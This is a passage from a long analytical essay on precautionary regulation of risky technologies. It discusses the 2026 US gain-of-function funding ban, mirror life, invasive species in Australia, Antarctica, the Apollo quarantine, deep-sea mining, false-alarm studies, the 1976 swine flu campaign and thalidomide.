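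Whether the risk is worth taking depends on what the experiments contribute. Fouchier argued that they help scientists understand, predict and prevent pandemics. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that nobody had ever identified a pandemic influenza strain before it caused a pandemic, and that the experiments should be compared with other research the same money could fund. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, drew the same test from the Nuremberg Code on medical experiments, which permits risk to human life only if no safer method would bring the benefit. The comparison with alternatives seems to be the critics' best argument, because it holds even if the true risk is near the bottom of their estimated range.

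### The funding ban of July 2026

The White House published a new framework in May 2024 that covered more germs and more kinds of experiment. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the New York Times that Lipsitch gave it an A minus but was disappointed that the public would learn few details about risky projects. The framework was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump ordered a replacement and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime.

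The order allowed 120 days for a new policy, but the White House took more than 14 months. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, reports 40 suspended projects. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is usually curable. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) protested on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspensions were holding back treatments and tests for infectious diseases.

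The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for an experiment that meets two conditions. First, it must aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes:

1. making a germ more harmful
2. weakening immunity or vaccines against it
3. helping it resist drugs or evade detection
4. helping it survive or spread
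5. changing which species or tissues it infects
6. making people, animals or plants more vulnerable to it
7. recreating an extinct germ

Second, the experiment must be capable of seriously harming society, for example by overwhelming hospitals. If scientists think an experiment only might have one of these outcomes, a new independent board must review it before an agency can fund it. Researchers who fail to report forbidden work can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy does not cover purely computational research unless it involves foreign countries or institutions of concern, but it sets up a group to monitor the use of AI in biology.

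Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, defended the ban by arguing that some research is too risky to pursue at all, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The government also argues that judging experiments by their possible consequences is better than relying on a list of germs. Judging by consequences does have an advantage, since an experiment can make an unlisted germ dangerous.

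Microbiologists object mainly to the wording. ASM (2026) finds the boundary between forbidden and reviewable research unclear, and warns that broad definitions and heavy penalties will weaken preparation for outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. Even Lipsitch is unsure what the policy will do, and told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that it could prove anything from "too permissive to too restrictive".

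The critics have a point about the definitions. Scientists often adapt a human virus to mice, which changes the species it infects but usually doesn't make it more dangerous to people. Such work is legal to fund only because of the second condition, so a great deal depends on how reviewers interpret that condition. A footnote adds that reviewers should weigh the benefits for new medicines against the harm, which is hard to reconcile with an outright ban.

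The ban also covers only federal money, so companies and foreign laboratories may continue with their own funds. The government has said only that a working group will consider rules for private research. Agencies had until October 2026 to set up the review board and until November to issue guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the suspended projects on hold until its own requirements were ready. The suspension had no expiry date, so researchers whose work turned out to be harmless had to wait for the government to finish its rules.

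NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines covered engineered organisms but not natural germs, though natural germs had caused nearly all the known laboratory infections. In August 2026 NIH proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy for all biological hazards. The draft would require institutions to report any confirmed or suspected laboratory infection, which could supply some of the data that Fouchier and his critics lacked when they were arguing.

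### Mirror life

The July 2026 policy also forbids federal funding for mirror life, which nobody can yet make. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and life uses almost entirely one form of each. Mirror life, which participants discussed at Asilomar in 2025, would use the opposite forms.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria (*Alerte à la biologie miroir*, CNRS Le journal). Some had been working towards mirror cells themselves. The group feared that immune systems would struggle to fight mirror bacteria, because the body recognises germs partly by the shape of their molecules. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) explains that crops, livestock and wild animals might be just as vulnerable, and that the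 viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might not attack mirror ones. The bacteria could then spread through the environment with little to stop them.

Some doubt that mirror bacteria could find enough to eat, because most food has the wrong handedness for them. The scientists who gave the warning answered that some nutrients have no handedness. Nobody can settle the question directly without making the organism, but researchers can safely study parts of it, for example by testing how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules.

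Few scientists defend making a mirror organism, but researchers disagree about how far short of one to stop, because mirror molecules are useful in themselves. Mirror proteins seem to last longer in the body and provoke weaker immune reactions, so they might make good drugs. Some researchers would stop before anyone builds a mirror version of the ribosome, the structure that assembles proteins in a cell, because building one would remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror organism. Others object that a mirror ribosome would be a good way to make those drugs and would still be far from a living cell.

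Other biologists are trying to build an ordinary cell from scratch, and someone might later combine their methods with mirror molecules. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisers warned that continued progress could make mirror life cheaper to create and allow more people to attempt it. A limit that applies only to the finished organism would be easy to accept but might therefore come too late. Limiting earlier research would mean giving up useful medicine and restricting people who have no interest in mirror life.

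Caution about mirror organisms disrupts less research than caution about H5N1 did. Fouchier's critics were asking working laboratories to give up funded projects, whereas no group is known to be trying to make a mirror organism. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), published in November by the research organisation RAND, confirms that nobody has created one. RAND thinks scientists might be able to in ten to thirty years. According to Huxiu, no government had passed a law against the research by September 2026. The American funding ban covers the creation of mirror organisms but does not mention mirror molecules. Officials must review the policy at least every four years, so they should have to reconsider that distinction at least twice before the earliest date in RAND's estimate.

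## What happened when people entered new territories

A living thing that spreads by itself is hard to remove once released. People have often carried germs, plants and animals to places that had never had them, so the results are a good test of whether harm can be repaired after someone notices it. In the Americas and Australia, most of the harm could not be repaired. Governments wrote rules for Antarctica, space and the deep seabed before large-scale use began, but they found this much easier where there was little money to be made.

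### The Americas after 1492

Columbus reached the Caribbean in October 1492. Over the next century or so, war, forced labour and diseases from Europe and Africa killed most of the people living in the Americas.

Nobody had counted them beforehand, and modern estimates differ more than tenfold. In 1939 the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber put the population in 1492 at 8.4 million. In 1966 Henry Dobyns, also an anthropologist, put it at 90 to 112 million. He took the lowest population on record, about 4.5 million, assumed that this was a twentieth or a twenty-fifth of the original number, and worked backwards:

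4.5 million × 20 = 90 million

The estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed death rate. If we assume the population fell to a tenth of its original size instead of a twentieth, the same method gives 45 million. In 2019 the geographer Alexander Koch and his colleagues combined regional estimates and arrived at a population of about 60 million, which had fallen by roughly 90 per cent by 1600. The historian David Henige thinks the early records are too poor to support the high figures. Even if Kroeber was right, the population almost halved when it fell to 4.5 million.

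Historians also disagree about what caused the deaths. Alfred Crosby argued in the 1970s that epidemics caused most of them, because people in the Americas had no immunity to smallpox or measles. David Jones, a historian of medicine, replied that hunger, overwork and flight made the epidemics much deadlier.

Whether the island of Hispaniola supports Jones depends on how many people lived there in 1492, and estimates run from tens of thousands to 8 million. In 1514, after colonists had been forcing people to dig for gold for years, Spanish officials counted only about 26,000 Indigenous people on the island. The first well-documented smallpox epidemic came four years later. A genetic study in 2021 favoured the low end of the 1492 estimates, in which case the fall before smallpox may have been modest.

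The two explanations are more compatible than they appear in the dispute. Five epidemics that each killed 40 per cent of the population would leave 8 per cent alive only if numbers did not recover in between. Populations usually recover after an epidemic, but forced labour and the loss of farmland made recovery much harder.

The epidemics were a case of ignorance, since nobody in 1492 could have explained how smallpox spread, but slavery was not. In 1511 the friar Antonio de Montesinos preached to the colonists of Hispaniola that they were in mortal sin for their cruelty. In 1542 the Spanish crown banned the enslavement of Indigenous people and stopped colonists from leaving their grants of forced labour to their heirs. Colonists in Peru rebelled and killed the viceroy, and the crown gave up the rule on inheritance. After fifty years, too many people made their living from the system, which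 is the entrenchment Collingridge described.

The crown and the colonists made the decisions and took the silver, while the people who died had no say. In 1803, nearly three centuries after the first smallpox epidemic, Spain sent an expedition to carry the new vaccine across the Atlantic. The vaccine protected people then living, but it could not undo the earlier deaths, so "cleaning up" is a poor description. Slower contact might have spaced out the epidemics and given survivors time to plant crops, though the diseases would probably have arrived eventually.

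### Rabbits and cane toads in Australia

Thomas Austin, a landowner in Victoria, received 24 rabbits from England at Christmas 1859 for hunting. Their descendants spread at about 100 kilometres a year and occupied most of Australia's habitable land within about fifty years.

Austin had some reason to think his rabbits would be harmless. Settlers had imported rabbits in about 90 shipments since 1788 without causing an invasion. In 2022 the geneticist Joel Alves and his colleagues traced most of Australia's rabbits to Austin's batch, which included wild-caught animals, and suggested that their wild ancestry helped them survive. Seventy years without an invasion had therefore been falsely reassuring, because most of the rabbits imported earlier were tamer.

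Australians have tried to control the rabbits ever since.

| Measure | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fence across Western Australia, more than 1,800 km long | 1901–1907 | Rabbits got past it before workers finished it |
| Myxoma virus | 1950 | Numbers fell from about 600 million to 100 million in two years, then partly recovered |
| Rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus | 1995 | Numbers fell by up to 95 per cent in some dry areas, then partly recovered |

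The original strain of the myxoma virus killed more than 99 per cent of the rabbits it infected. Milder strains soon replaced it because rabbits that lived longer spread the virus to more rabbits. The surviving rabbits also passed on their resistance. The second virus escaped from a quarantine trial on an island before officials had approved its release.

These viruses were well worth using. By one estimate, they brought farmers A$70 billion in benefits over sixty years. But Australia has only limited the harm from rabbits, which still cost farming about A$200 million a year and threaten hundreds of native species.

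Introducing cane toads to Queensland was a more deliberate mistake. In June 1935 Reginald Mungomery, who worked for the state's sugar research stations, imported about 100 toads from Hawaii to eat the beetles damaging sugar cane. He bred them and released about 2,400 that August. Walter Froggatt, a retired government entomologist, warned that the toads might become a great pest, and the federal government banned further releases. Queensland's politicians objected, and the federal government lifted the ban in 1936. By March 1937 the stations had released about 62,000 young toads.

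The toads did not control the beetles, which spend much of their lives out of a toad's reach. Farmers solved the problem in the 1940s with an insecticide. The toads poisoned native predators that tried to eat them, including large lizards and the northern quoll, a small marsupial. The invasion front also sped up, from about 10 kilometres a year to about 50, because the fastest toads bred with one another at the front.

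Trapping has removed toads from small areas but has not stopped the invasion. Researchers have had more success teaching predators to avoid toads by releasing small toads that make a lizard sick without killing it. This saves some lizards but does not remove the toads.

Froggatt's warning was a good opportunity for precaution. Pests were already damaging the sugar cane, and delay would have let that continue, but a few months of feeding trials in enclosures would probably have shown that the toads were little use. Most of the harm fell on farmers outside the sugar industry, Aboriginal people who hunted the lizards, and the animals themselves, rather than on the people who made the decision.

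People can sometimes repair the damage from an introduced species. Prickly pear, a cactus that settlers introduced, covered about 24 million hectares of eastern Australia by the 1920s. Scientists tested an Argentine moth whose caterpillars eat the cactus and confirmed that, unlike the toad, it had a narrow diet. They released the moth in 1926, and its caterpillars cleared most of the land within about seven years.

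Australia now applies strong precaution to new species. People may import a live animal only if it is on an approved list, and officials screen new plants for their potential to become weeds. The ecologist Reuben Keller and his colleagues calculated in 2007 that the plant screening would save about US$1.7 billion over fifty years, even after accounting for harmless plants it wrongly kept out. Strong precaution works unusually well here because one bad species can cause permanent damage, while most rejected plants have close substitutes.

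### Antarctica

Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty on 1 December 1959. It reserves the continent for peaceful purposes, bans nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste there, and gives its main parties the right to inspect one another's bases.

The signatories of the Antarctic Treaty had practical reasons to agree. Seven of them claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and Britain overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of these claims but kept the right to make their own. The treaty let the signatories avoid a dispute over claims, because nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim. Scientists from all twelve countries had also just worked together there during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, and they wanted to continue.

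The 1959 Antarctic Treaty did not mention mining. In 1988, after years of negotiation, governments agreed on a convention that would have allowed it under strict conditions. Two oil spills in early 1989, one from an Argentine ship off the Antarctic coast, strengthened public opposition, and later that year Australia and France refused to ratify the convention. In October 1991 governments instead signed the Madrid Protocol, which bans all mineral activity except scientific research. It came into force in 1998.

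Countries gave up very little by banning mining in Antarctica. Ice averaging about two kilometres thick covers nearly all the land, nobody had found a deposit worth mining, and oil had become cheap in 1986. Companies might have stayed away even without the ban.

The mining ban has no expiry date, although people often say it ends in 2048. From that year, any of the treaty's main parties may ask for a conference to review it. Lifting the ban would require new binding rules on mining, and all 26 countries that had full voting rights in 1991 would have to ratify the change. However, a country could withdraw from the protocol if an amendment it proposed had not come into force within three years.

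Whaling is a useful comparison because it was already profitable when the Antarctic Treaty was signed in 1959. The treaty left whaling to the International Whaling Commission, whose members set quotas far too high. By the early 1970s, whalers had reduced the number of Antarctic blue whales from about 239,000 to a few hundred. The population has grown since hunting stopped, but after half a century it is still a small fraction of its former size.

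### The Apollo quarantine

For years before the first Moon landing, officials worried that astronauts might bring back germs, Scoles reports in *Cosmic luck*. A germ that had never been exposed to life on Earth was unlikely to infect people, but nobody had examined a piece of the Moon. In July 1969 NASA put the Apollo 11 crew, their spacecraft and the samples into quarantine for 21 days. Scientists checked the astronauts for signs of infection and exposed animals and plants to Moon dust. *Defending against hypothetical moon life during Apollo 11* explains that they released the crew once the tests had shown nothing unusual.

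Dagomar Degroot, an environmental historian, found in the archives that the containment would not have worked, even though the plan was strongly precautionary. *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes* (Degroot, 2023) describes leaks and equipment failures at the receiving laboratory in Houston, where about two dozen workers were exposed to lunar material and had to go into quarantine themselves.

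The Apollo 11 quarantine had probably failed before the astronauts reached Houston. The capsule vented air as it came down, and recovery divers opened it in the Pacific, according to IFLScience's *After returning from the moon the Apollo 11 crew quarantined*, so any microbes could have escaped into the sea. According to Degroot, the quarantine "looked like a success only because it was not needed".

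NASA broke quarantine in these ways to protect the crew. With the astronauts inside, a sealed capsule could have overheated, and hoisting it onto a ship could have killed them if a cable broke. These dangers to three men were familiar and immediate, unlike the hypothetical risk of Moon germs infecting everyone else. NASA's choice may have been right if such germs were unlikely enough, but then it should not have presented the quarantine as a reliable barrier.

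Even a perfect 21-day quarantine would have missed a disease that took longer to appear. A robot could have brought back a small sealed sample before astronauts landed, using the approach a Soviet probe took in 1970. This form of staged release would have taken time, and the United States was racing to land people before the Soviet Union did. NASA ended the quarantine after Apollo 14 in 1971, once three crews had come back healthy and scientists had found no life in the samples.

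### Planetary protection rules today

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires countries to avoid contaminating other worlds and to avoid harming the Earth by bringing back extraterrestrial matter. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, maintains detailed guidelines for meeting these requirements. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the main space agencies generally follow them.

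The guidelines match precautions to the destination, much as Asilomar matched containment to the experiment. Material from the Moon now needs no quarantine. Samples from Mars, or from Jupiter's moon Europa, must stay sealed until scientists have sterilised them or shown them to be safe. The guidelines also protect the destination from contamination by spacecraft, so a mission to Europa must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of contaminating its ocean.

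Planners of Mars sample missions have aimed for less than a one in a million chance of releasing an unsterilised particle. This is much stricter than Compton's limit for the atomic bomb, even though the permitted probability is only slightly lower, because a released particle would probably contain nothing alive. Critics think such rules are excessive, since rocks from Mars have been landing on Earth for billions of years. That history is less reassuring about fragile organisms than about hardy ones, because fragile organisms might survive a few months in a sealed container but not a long journey inside a rock.

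Gizmodo's *Biologists Want NASA to Build a Quarantine Lab for Alien Germs* describes a proposal to examine such samples on the Moon rather than on Earth. One of its proposers is an invasive species biologist. The idea avoids the weakest part of the Apollo plan, the return through the air and sea, but a laboratory on the Moon would be extremely expensive, and its staff could still bring germs back when they came home.

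### What old mining tests show about the seabed

Potato-sized lumps of metal ore, called nodules, lie on large parts of the deep ocean floor and contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. The richest known area is the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico. No company has yet mined the deep seabed commercially, but scientists have revisited several places where people tested equipment or simulated mining.

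| Place | Disturbance | Time until the survey | What scientists found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarion-Clipperton Zone | Mining machine, 1979 | 44 years | Tracks still visible; small mobile animals returning; large fixed animals still rare |
| Peru Basin | Plough pulled repeatedly across about 11 km², 1989 | 26 years | Tracks still visible; fewer animals that filter food from the water; up to 30 per cent fewer microbes |
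| Clarion-Clipperton Zone | Trial of a modern collector, 2022 | 2 months | 37 per cent fewer small animals in the tracks, and 32 per cent fewer species |

Some life comes back. Daniel Jones of Britain's National Oceanography Centre, who led the study of the 1979 site, also found little lasting effect in nearby areas where the machine's only impact was the sediment it stirred up. But many animals live attached to the nodules, which grow only a few millimetres in a million years, so where a machine has removed the nodules, that habitat will not recover on a human timescale.

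These tests may make recovery look easier than it would be after real mining, because animals could move back in from untouched seabed a short distance away. Suppose a mine collected 3 million tonnes of nodules a year from seabed with 15 kilograms on each square metre:

3,000,000,000 kg ÷ 15 kg per m² = 200,000,000 m², or 200 km² a year

That annual area is about 18 times the area of the Peru Basin experiment. Larger tests would give better evidence but would also destroy more seabed.

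Supporters of seabed mining point out that the metals have to come from somewhere, and that nickel mines on land destroy rainforest. In *MMA Drives Next Step in America's Offshore Critical Mineral Strategy* (2026), the US Marine Minerals Administration stresses supply chains and China's dominance. Opponents reply that many electric cars already use batteries without nickel or cobalt, so demand for these metals may shrink. Both arguments concern what would be lost by delaying. That loss is real but hard to estimate, though the nodules would still be there to mine later.

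### The International Seabed Authority and the call for a pause

Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, the seabed beyond national waters is the "common heritage of humankind". The International Seabed Authority (ISA) decides who may explore or mine it. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), the ISA has issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors but has not permitted commercial mining.

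The ISA is still negotiating its mining code. In 2021 Nauru, a small Pacific state that sponsors one of the contractors, invoked a clause that gave the ISA two years to finish. The deadline passed in July 2023 without a code. At the end of the July 2026 session, 46 countries supported a moratorium or precautionary pause, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). Other members want the rules finished so that mining can begin.

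The two sides disagree partly about how much evidence is enough. Vanuatu asked delegates in July to distinguish the best available science from sufficient science, a useful distinction because the best evidence may still be very thin. Delegates discussed it without reaching consensus. They also could not agree on whether anyone can yet put a price on the environmental damage, or on how to compensate countries whose mines on land would lose business.

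Waiting has also slowed some of the research that would help settle the question. The head of the ISA's technical commission reported that many contractors had spent much less on exploration than planned, and that they blamed the lack of rules. The commission also found large gaps in the basic data needed to set environmental limits, PINA reports in *Deep-sea mining talks end without a framework… again* (2026). A moratorium would be more useful if governments paid for this research instead of leaving so much of it to companies that hope to mine.

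### American licensing in December 2026

The United States never ratified the convention. A 1980 law that Congress meant to be temporary allows the government to license American companies to mine in international waters. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up these licences. ISA members objected in July 2026 that mining without the ISA's permission would break international law.

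The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, is the furthest along. Its American subsidiary applied for exploration licences in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone in July 2025, and the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) has certified the application, an early step towards approval. The Center for Biological Diversity and another conservation group sued on 30 September 2026, arguing that NOAA had not let the public see the relevant studies (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026).

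The company has also filed a combined application to explore and mine. NOAA (2026) found that the application contained all the required information and held a public hearing on 13 October. The company expected a decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). According to the trade magazine WorkBoat, NOAA still has to decide whether to certify the application and, if it does, prepare an environmental impact statement.

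Other companies related to The Metals Company hold ISA contracts for exploration, and the ISA is examining whether contractors have followed its rules. Two of these companies, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, challenged the inquiry before an international tribunal. On 18 July the tribunal told the ISA to explain its procedure and told both sides to avoid making the dispute worse. The ISA nevertheless extended the Nauru-sponsored contract that month, while governments stressed that the extension did not mean they approved of the company's conduct.

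The United States is also leasing seabed in its own waters, where the ISA has no authority. On 19 November it auctioned two areas off American Samoa, totalling about 127,500 square kilometres. The start-up Wetstone bid the minimum of $3 million for each, or about 19 cents an acre. The leases allow mapping and environmental surveys but not yet mining (Seas At Risk, *US moves ahead with first deep-sea mining leases*, 2026).

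Three days before the auction, a federal judge, Jill Otake, threw out the government's finding that the sale was unlikely to harm protected species. The fisheries agency had assessed only the first surveys and "did not even attempt to consider potential effects of post-leasing activities", according to the ruling quoted in *Federal judge rules against administration in American Samoa seabed mining lease* (Williams, 2026). If officials assess each step of a project separately, every step may look harmless, and by the time they assess mining itself, a company will have spent years and a lot of money preparing for it.

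Otake did not forbid the sale, so the government went ahead. On 25 November she made the same ruling about a planned sale off the Northern Mariana Islands and Guam, and again did not block it. Officials had proposed holding that auction on 16 December, but they must publish a final notice at least 30 days beforehand. They had not published one by 30 November, Velez Gonzalez reports in *Federal judge voids species approval for Marianas deep-sea mining sale* (2026), so the auction cannot lawfully take place before the end of December.

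## What false alarms and delay have cost

Companies could still collect seabed nodules after a long pause, but some losses from delay are permanent. Approving a drug later does not help patients who died waiting for it. Critics of precaution argue that such losses, together with those from false alarms, outweigh the harm that precaution prevents. Researchers looking for needless regulations have found few, while economists estimating the losses from delay have found large ones. Both findings can be right, because a count of needless regulations does not measure the losses from delay.

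### The 88 alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner searched systematically for false alarms for the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume, because the 2001 collection's editors had failed to find firm examples. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that someone had described as needless regulation, most of them from four publications, including a book by Wildavsky.

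Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if it met two conditions. First, authorities must have acted against a suspected risk, for example with a ban, a restriction or a compulsory label. Second, later evidence must have shown with at least "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. The phrase comes from a scale used in climate science, where it means 67 to 95 per cent. For this evidence, they relied on international scientific panels where they could, then on national bodies, and otherwise on journal articles.

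| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain, which harmed mountain forests in the eastern United States |
| The evidence is unresolved | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Nobody regulated | 11 | The supposed link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat, which can form carcinogens but prevent botulism |
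| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Regulators can limit what is lost through caution, as they did with nitrites in cured meat. American officials decided against a ban in the late 1970s and instead required bacon producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar chemical, which helps keep nitrite from forming carcinogens. Over about twenty years, the nitrite left in cured meat fell by four-fifths, with no loss of protection against botulism.

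The four genuine false alarms were:

- **Saccharin.** In 1977 the United States required warning labels on this sweetener because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Most scientists now think it does not have this effect in people.
- **Food irradiation.** The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed companies to irradiate canned bacon in 1963, but withdrew permission in 1968 because animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving young. It approved no further foods until 1983, two years after a World Health Organization review found the method safe.
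- **Southern corn leaf blight.** In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize, because it expected this disease to destroy much of the crop. The blight returned but did far less damage than in the previous year, probably because of the weather.
- **Swine flu.** In 1976 the American government tried to vaccinate the whole population against an epidemic that never came.

One estimate put the savings from irradiating a tenth of American poultry at up to $50 million a year, so fifteen years without it might have cost as much as $750 million. But many shoppers avoided irradiated food even after the FDA allowed it, so regulation probably caused only part of that loss.

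Of these cases, only saccharin and food irradiation were false alarms about a technology. The swine flu alarm was about a disease, and officials responded by putting a new vaccine into wide use within weeks, so their precaution was also a fast deployment.

### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

In February 1976, laboratories identified a new influenza virus in army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. One recruit had died, and blood tests showed that the virus had spread among more than 200 others. It resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and people under 50 had no antibodies to it. Many experts also thought that influenza epidemics occurred roughly every eleven years and that one was due soon.

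Officials had to decide quickly because manufacturers grew influenza vaccine in fertilised eggs and had just finished the next season's supply. If the manufacturers slaughtered their roosters as usual, they could not start again for several months. David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), recommended buying enough vaccine for everyone. He argued that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness" (Sencer and Millar, 2006, *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*). President Gerald Ford agreed on 24 March.

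The campaign vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks that autumn. No epidemic appeared, but some recipients developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Officials stopped the campaign on 16 December. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979) counted 1,098 cases nationwide over four months, 532 of them in people who had recently been vaccinated. It put the extra risk at just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations, and a 2003 scientific review reached a similar figure.

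45,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 450 extra cases

Six of the first 99 vaccinated patients died, according to CDC's *Guillain-Barre Syndrome* (1976). If the same share of the 450 died, the vaccine killed about 25 people. The campaign cost the federal government more than $100 million and the states about $24 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, costing roughly another $100 million.

These losses were small beside those of a pandemic. The mild pandemic of 1968 killed about 33,000 Americans and cost the country $3.9 billion. If the vaccine, which reached about a fifth of the population, had prevented a fifth of the deaths in a similar pandemic, it would have saved 6,600 lives. On that assumption, vaccination would have saved more lives on average than the 25 it took if the chance of a pandemic was above about 0.4 per cent (25 ÷ 6,600). Most of the experts Sencer consulted thought a pandemic less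 likely than not, but few would have put the chance that low.

But the government could have made the vaccine and stored it, as one of CDC's advisers proposed. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who studied the episode for the government, support a similar course in the National Academies' *Reflections*. They point out that only the decision to make the vaccine was urgent. Officials could have waited for a clear trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size, before using it. This would have wasted most of the money if no pandemic came, but it would have prevented the nerve disorder.

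Sencer thought that distributing stored vaccine would take too long. In 1957, doctors had given only about a quarter of the available doses when the epidemic arrived. His objection was reasonable in March but much weaker by October, after eight months without another outbreak. By then researchers had also given the virus to six British volunteers, and none had become more than mildly ill.

Sencer and Millar, who helped run the campaign, still thought it better to overreact than underreact when lives are at stake, though they accepted that the decision to start vaccinating was open to serious question. The campaign improved the country's system for detecting disease and side effects. According to *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*, it also damaged public confidence and had a lasting effect on people's willingness to be vaccinated.

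### What the count of false alarms leaves out

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is misplaced. Their evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that most of the examples critics had published were poor. It cannot show how often regulation is needless, because the 88 cases were not chosen to be representative of regulations. The list also omits recombinant DNA, although NIH's 1976 rules would probably have met the definition.

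The total number of false alarms is uncertain because 32 of the risks remain unresolved. Strong evidence that something is harmless is very hard to obtain, and the international agency that classifies carcinogens had put only one substance in its "probably not carcinogenic" category. If half of the unresolved risks turned out not to exist, and authorities had acted against all of them, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 20. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also objected that many of the risks the study classified as real were highly uncertain.

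More seriously, the study counts only measures that governments took. If a company abandons a promising drug because the required tests cost too much, no government has banned it, and people may never learn whether it was safe. Similarly, Hansen and Tickner partly discount nuclear power because the United States never formally stopped building plants.

The study also leaves out research that opposition prevents. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) gives the example of research on reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth. Opponents have blocked even small experiments, partly on the grounds that nobody has shown the method to be safe, but it is hard to show that without experiments.

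Hansen and Tickner would probably reply that critics can claim almost any loss from products that never existed. They also argue that restrictions encourage companies to develop substitutes; saccharin, for example, had discouraged them from developing more expensive sweeteners. They suggest that authorities can correct a false alarm quickly, whereas the harm from a missed warning may last for decades.

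The first reply is a good reason to distrust precise figures for lost products, but it doesn't justify treating the loss as zero. The saccharin label did little harm because substitutes were available, but a patient with an otherwise untreatable disease has none. Authorities can also be slow to correct false alarms, as with food irradiation, which was delayed for fifteen years.

### Thalidomide and the slower approval of drugs

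In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who had just joined the FDA, thought the evidence of safety was inadequate and repeatedly asked for more. She became more suspicious after reading that some British users had developed nerve damage. In late 1961 doctors in West Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe limb defects in babies whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy. The company withdrew its application the following March.

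Thalidomide injured more than 10,000 babies worldwide. The United States had fewer than 20 known cases, some of them caused by tablets the company had given to doctors for trials. Kelsey's refusal to approve the drug is one of the clearest successes of precaution, but she did not predict the birth defects. The delay protected Americans because people in other countries were already using the drug, and the injuries to their babies revealed the danger. If every country had waited without better tests, they would have learned much less from the delay.

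Congress responded with a much stricter drug law in 1962. Companies now had to prove that a new drug worked, in addition to proving that it was safe. The FDA gained control over trials in people and no longer had to decide within 180 days. However, as *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) points out, Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the market under the old law. Her success is therefore strong evidence for requiring proof of safety, but not for requiring proof that a drug works. The thalidomide case also gives some support to stricter control of trials, which might have protected the Americans who received samples.

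American companies introduced an average of 41.5 new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970, excluding new combinations and copies of existing drugs. To estimate the effect of the 1962 law, the economist Sam Peltzman built a statistical model of the earlier years, based mainly on the size of the drug market and the number of drugs already available. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole fall to the law.

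If the missing drugs were useless, nobody lost much. To check whether they were, Peltzman used the American Medical Association's evaluations of new drugs. He classed a drug as doubtful if it might not work or seemed no better than a cheaper one.

| Drugs introduced | Number evaluated | Doubtful | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1960–1962 | 80 | 16 | 20 per cent |
| 1964–1970 | 94 | 9 | 10 per cent |

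If these shares apply to all the new drugs, the yearly number of doubtful ones fell by about 7, from 8.3 to 1.5, and the yearly number of useful ones fell by about 19, from 33.2 to 14.6. Peltzman estimated that the law's net cost to patients was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on drug purchases.

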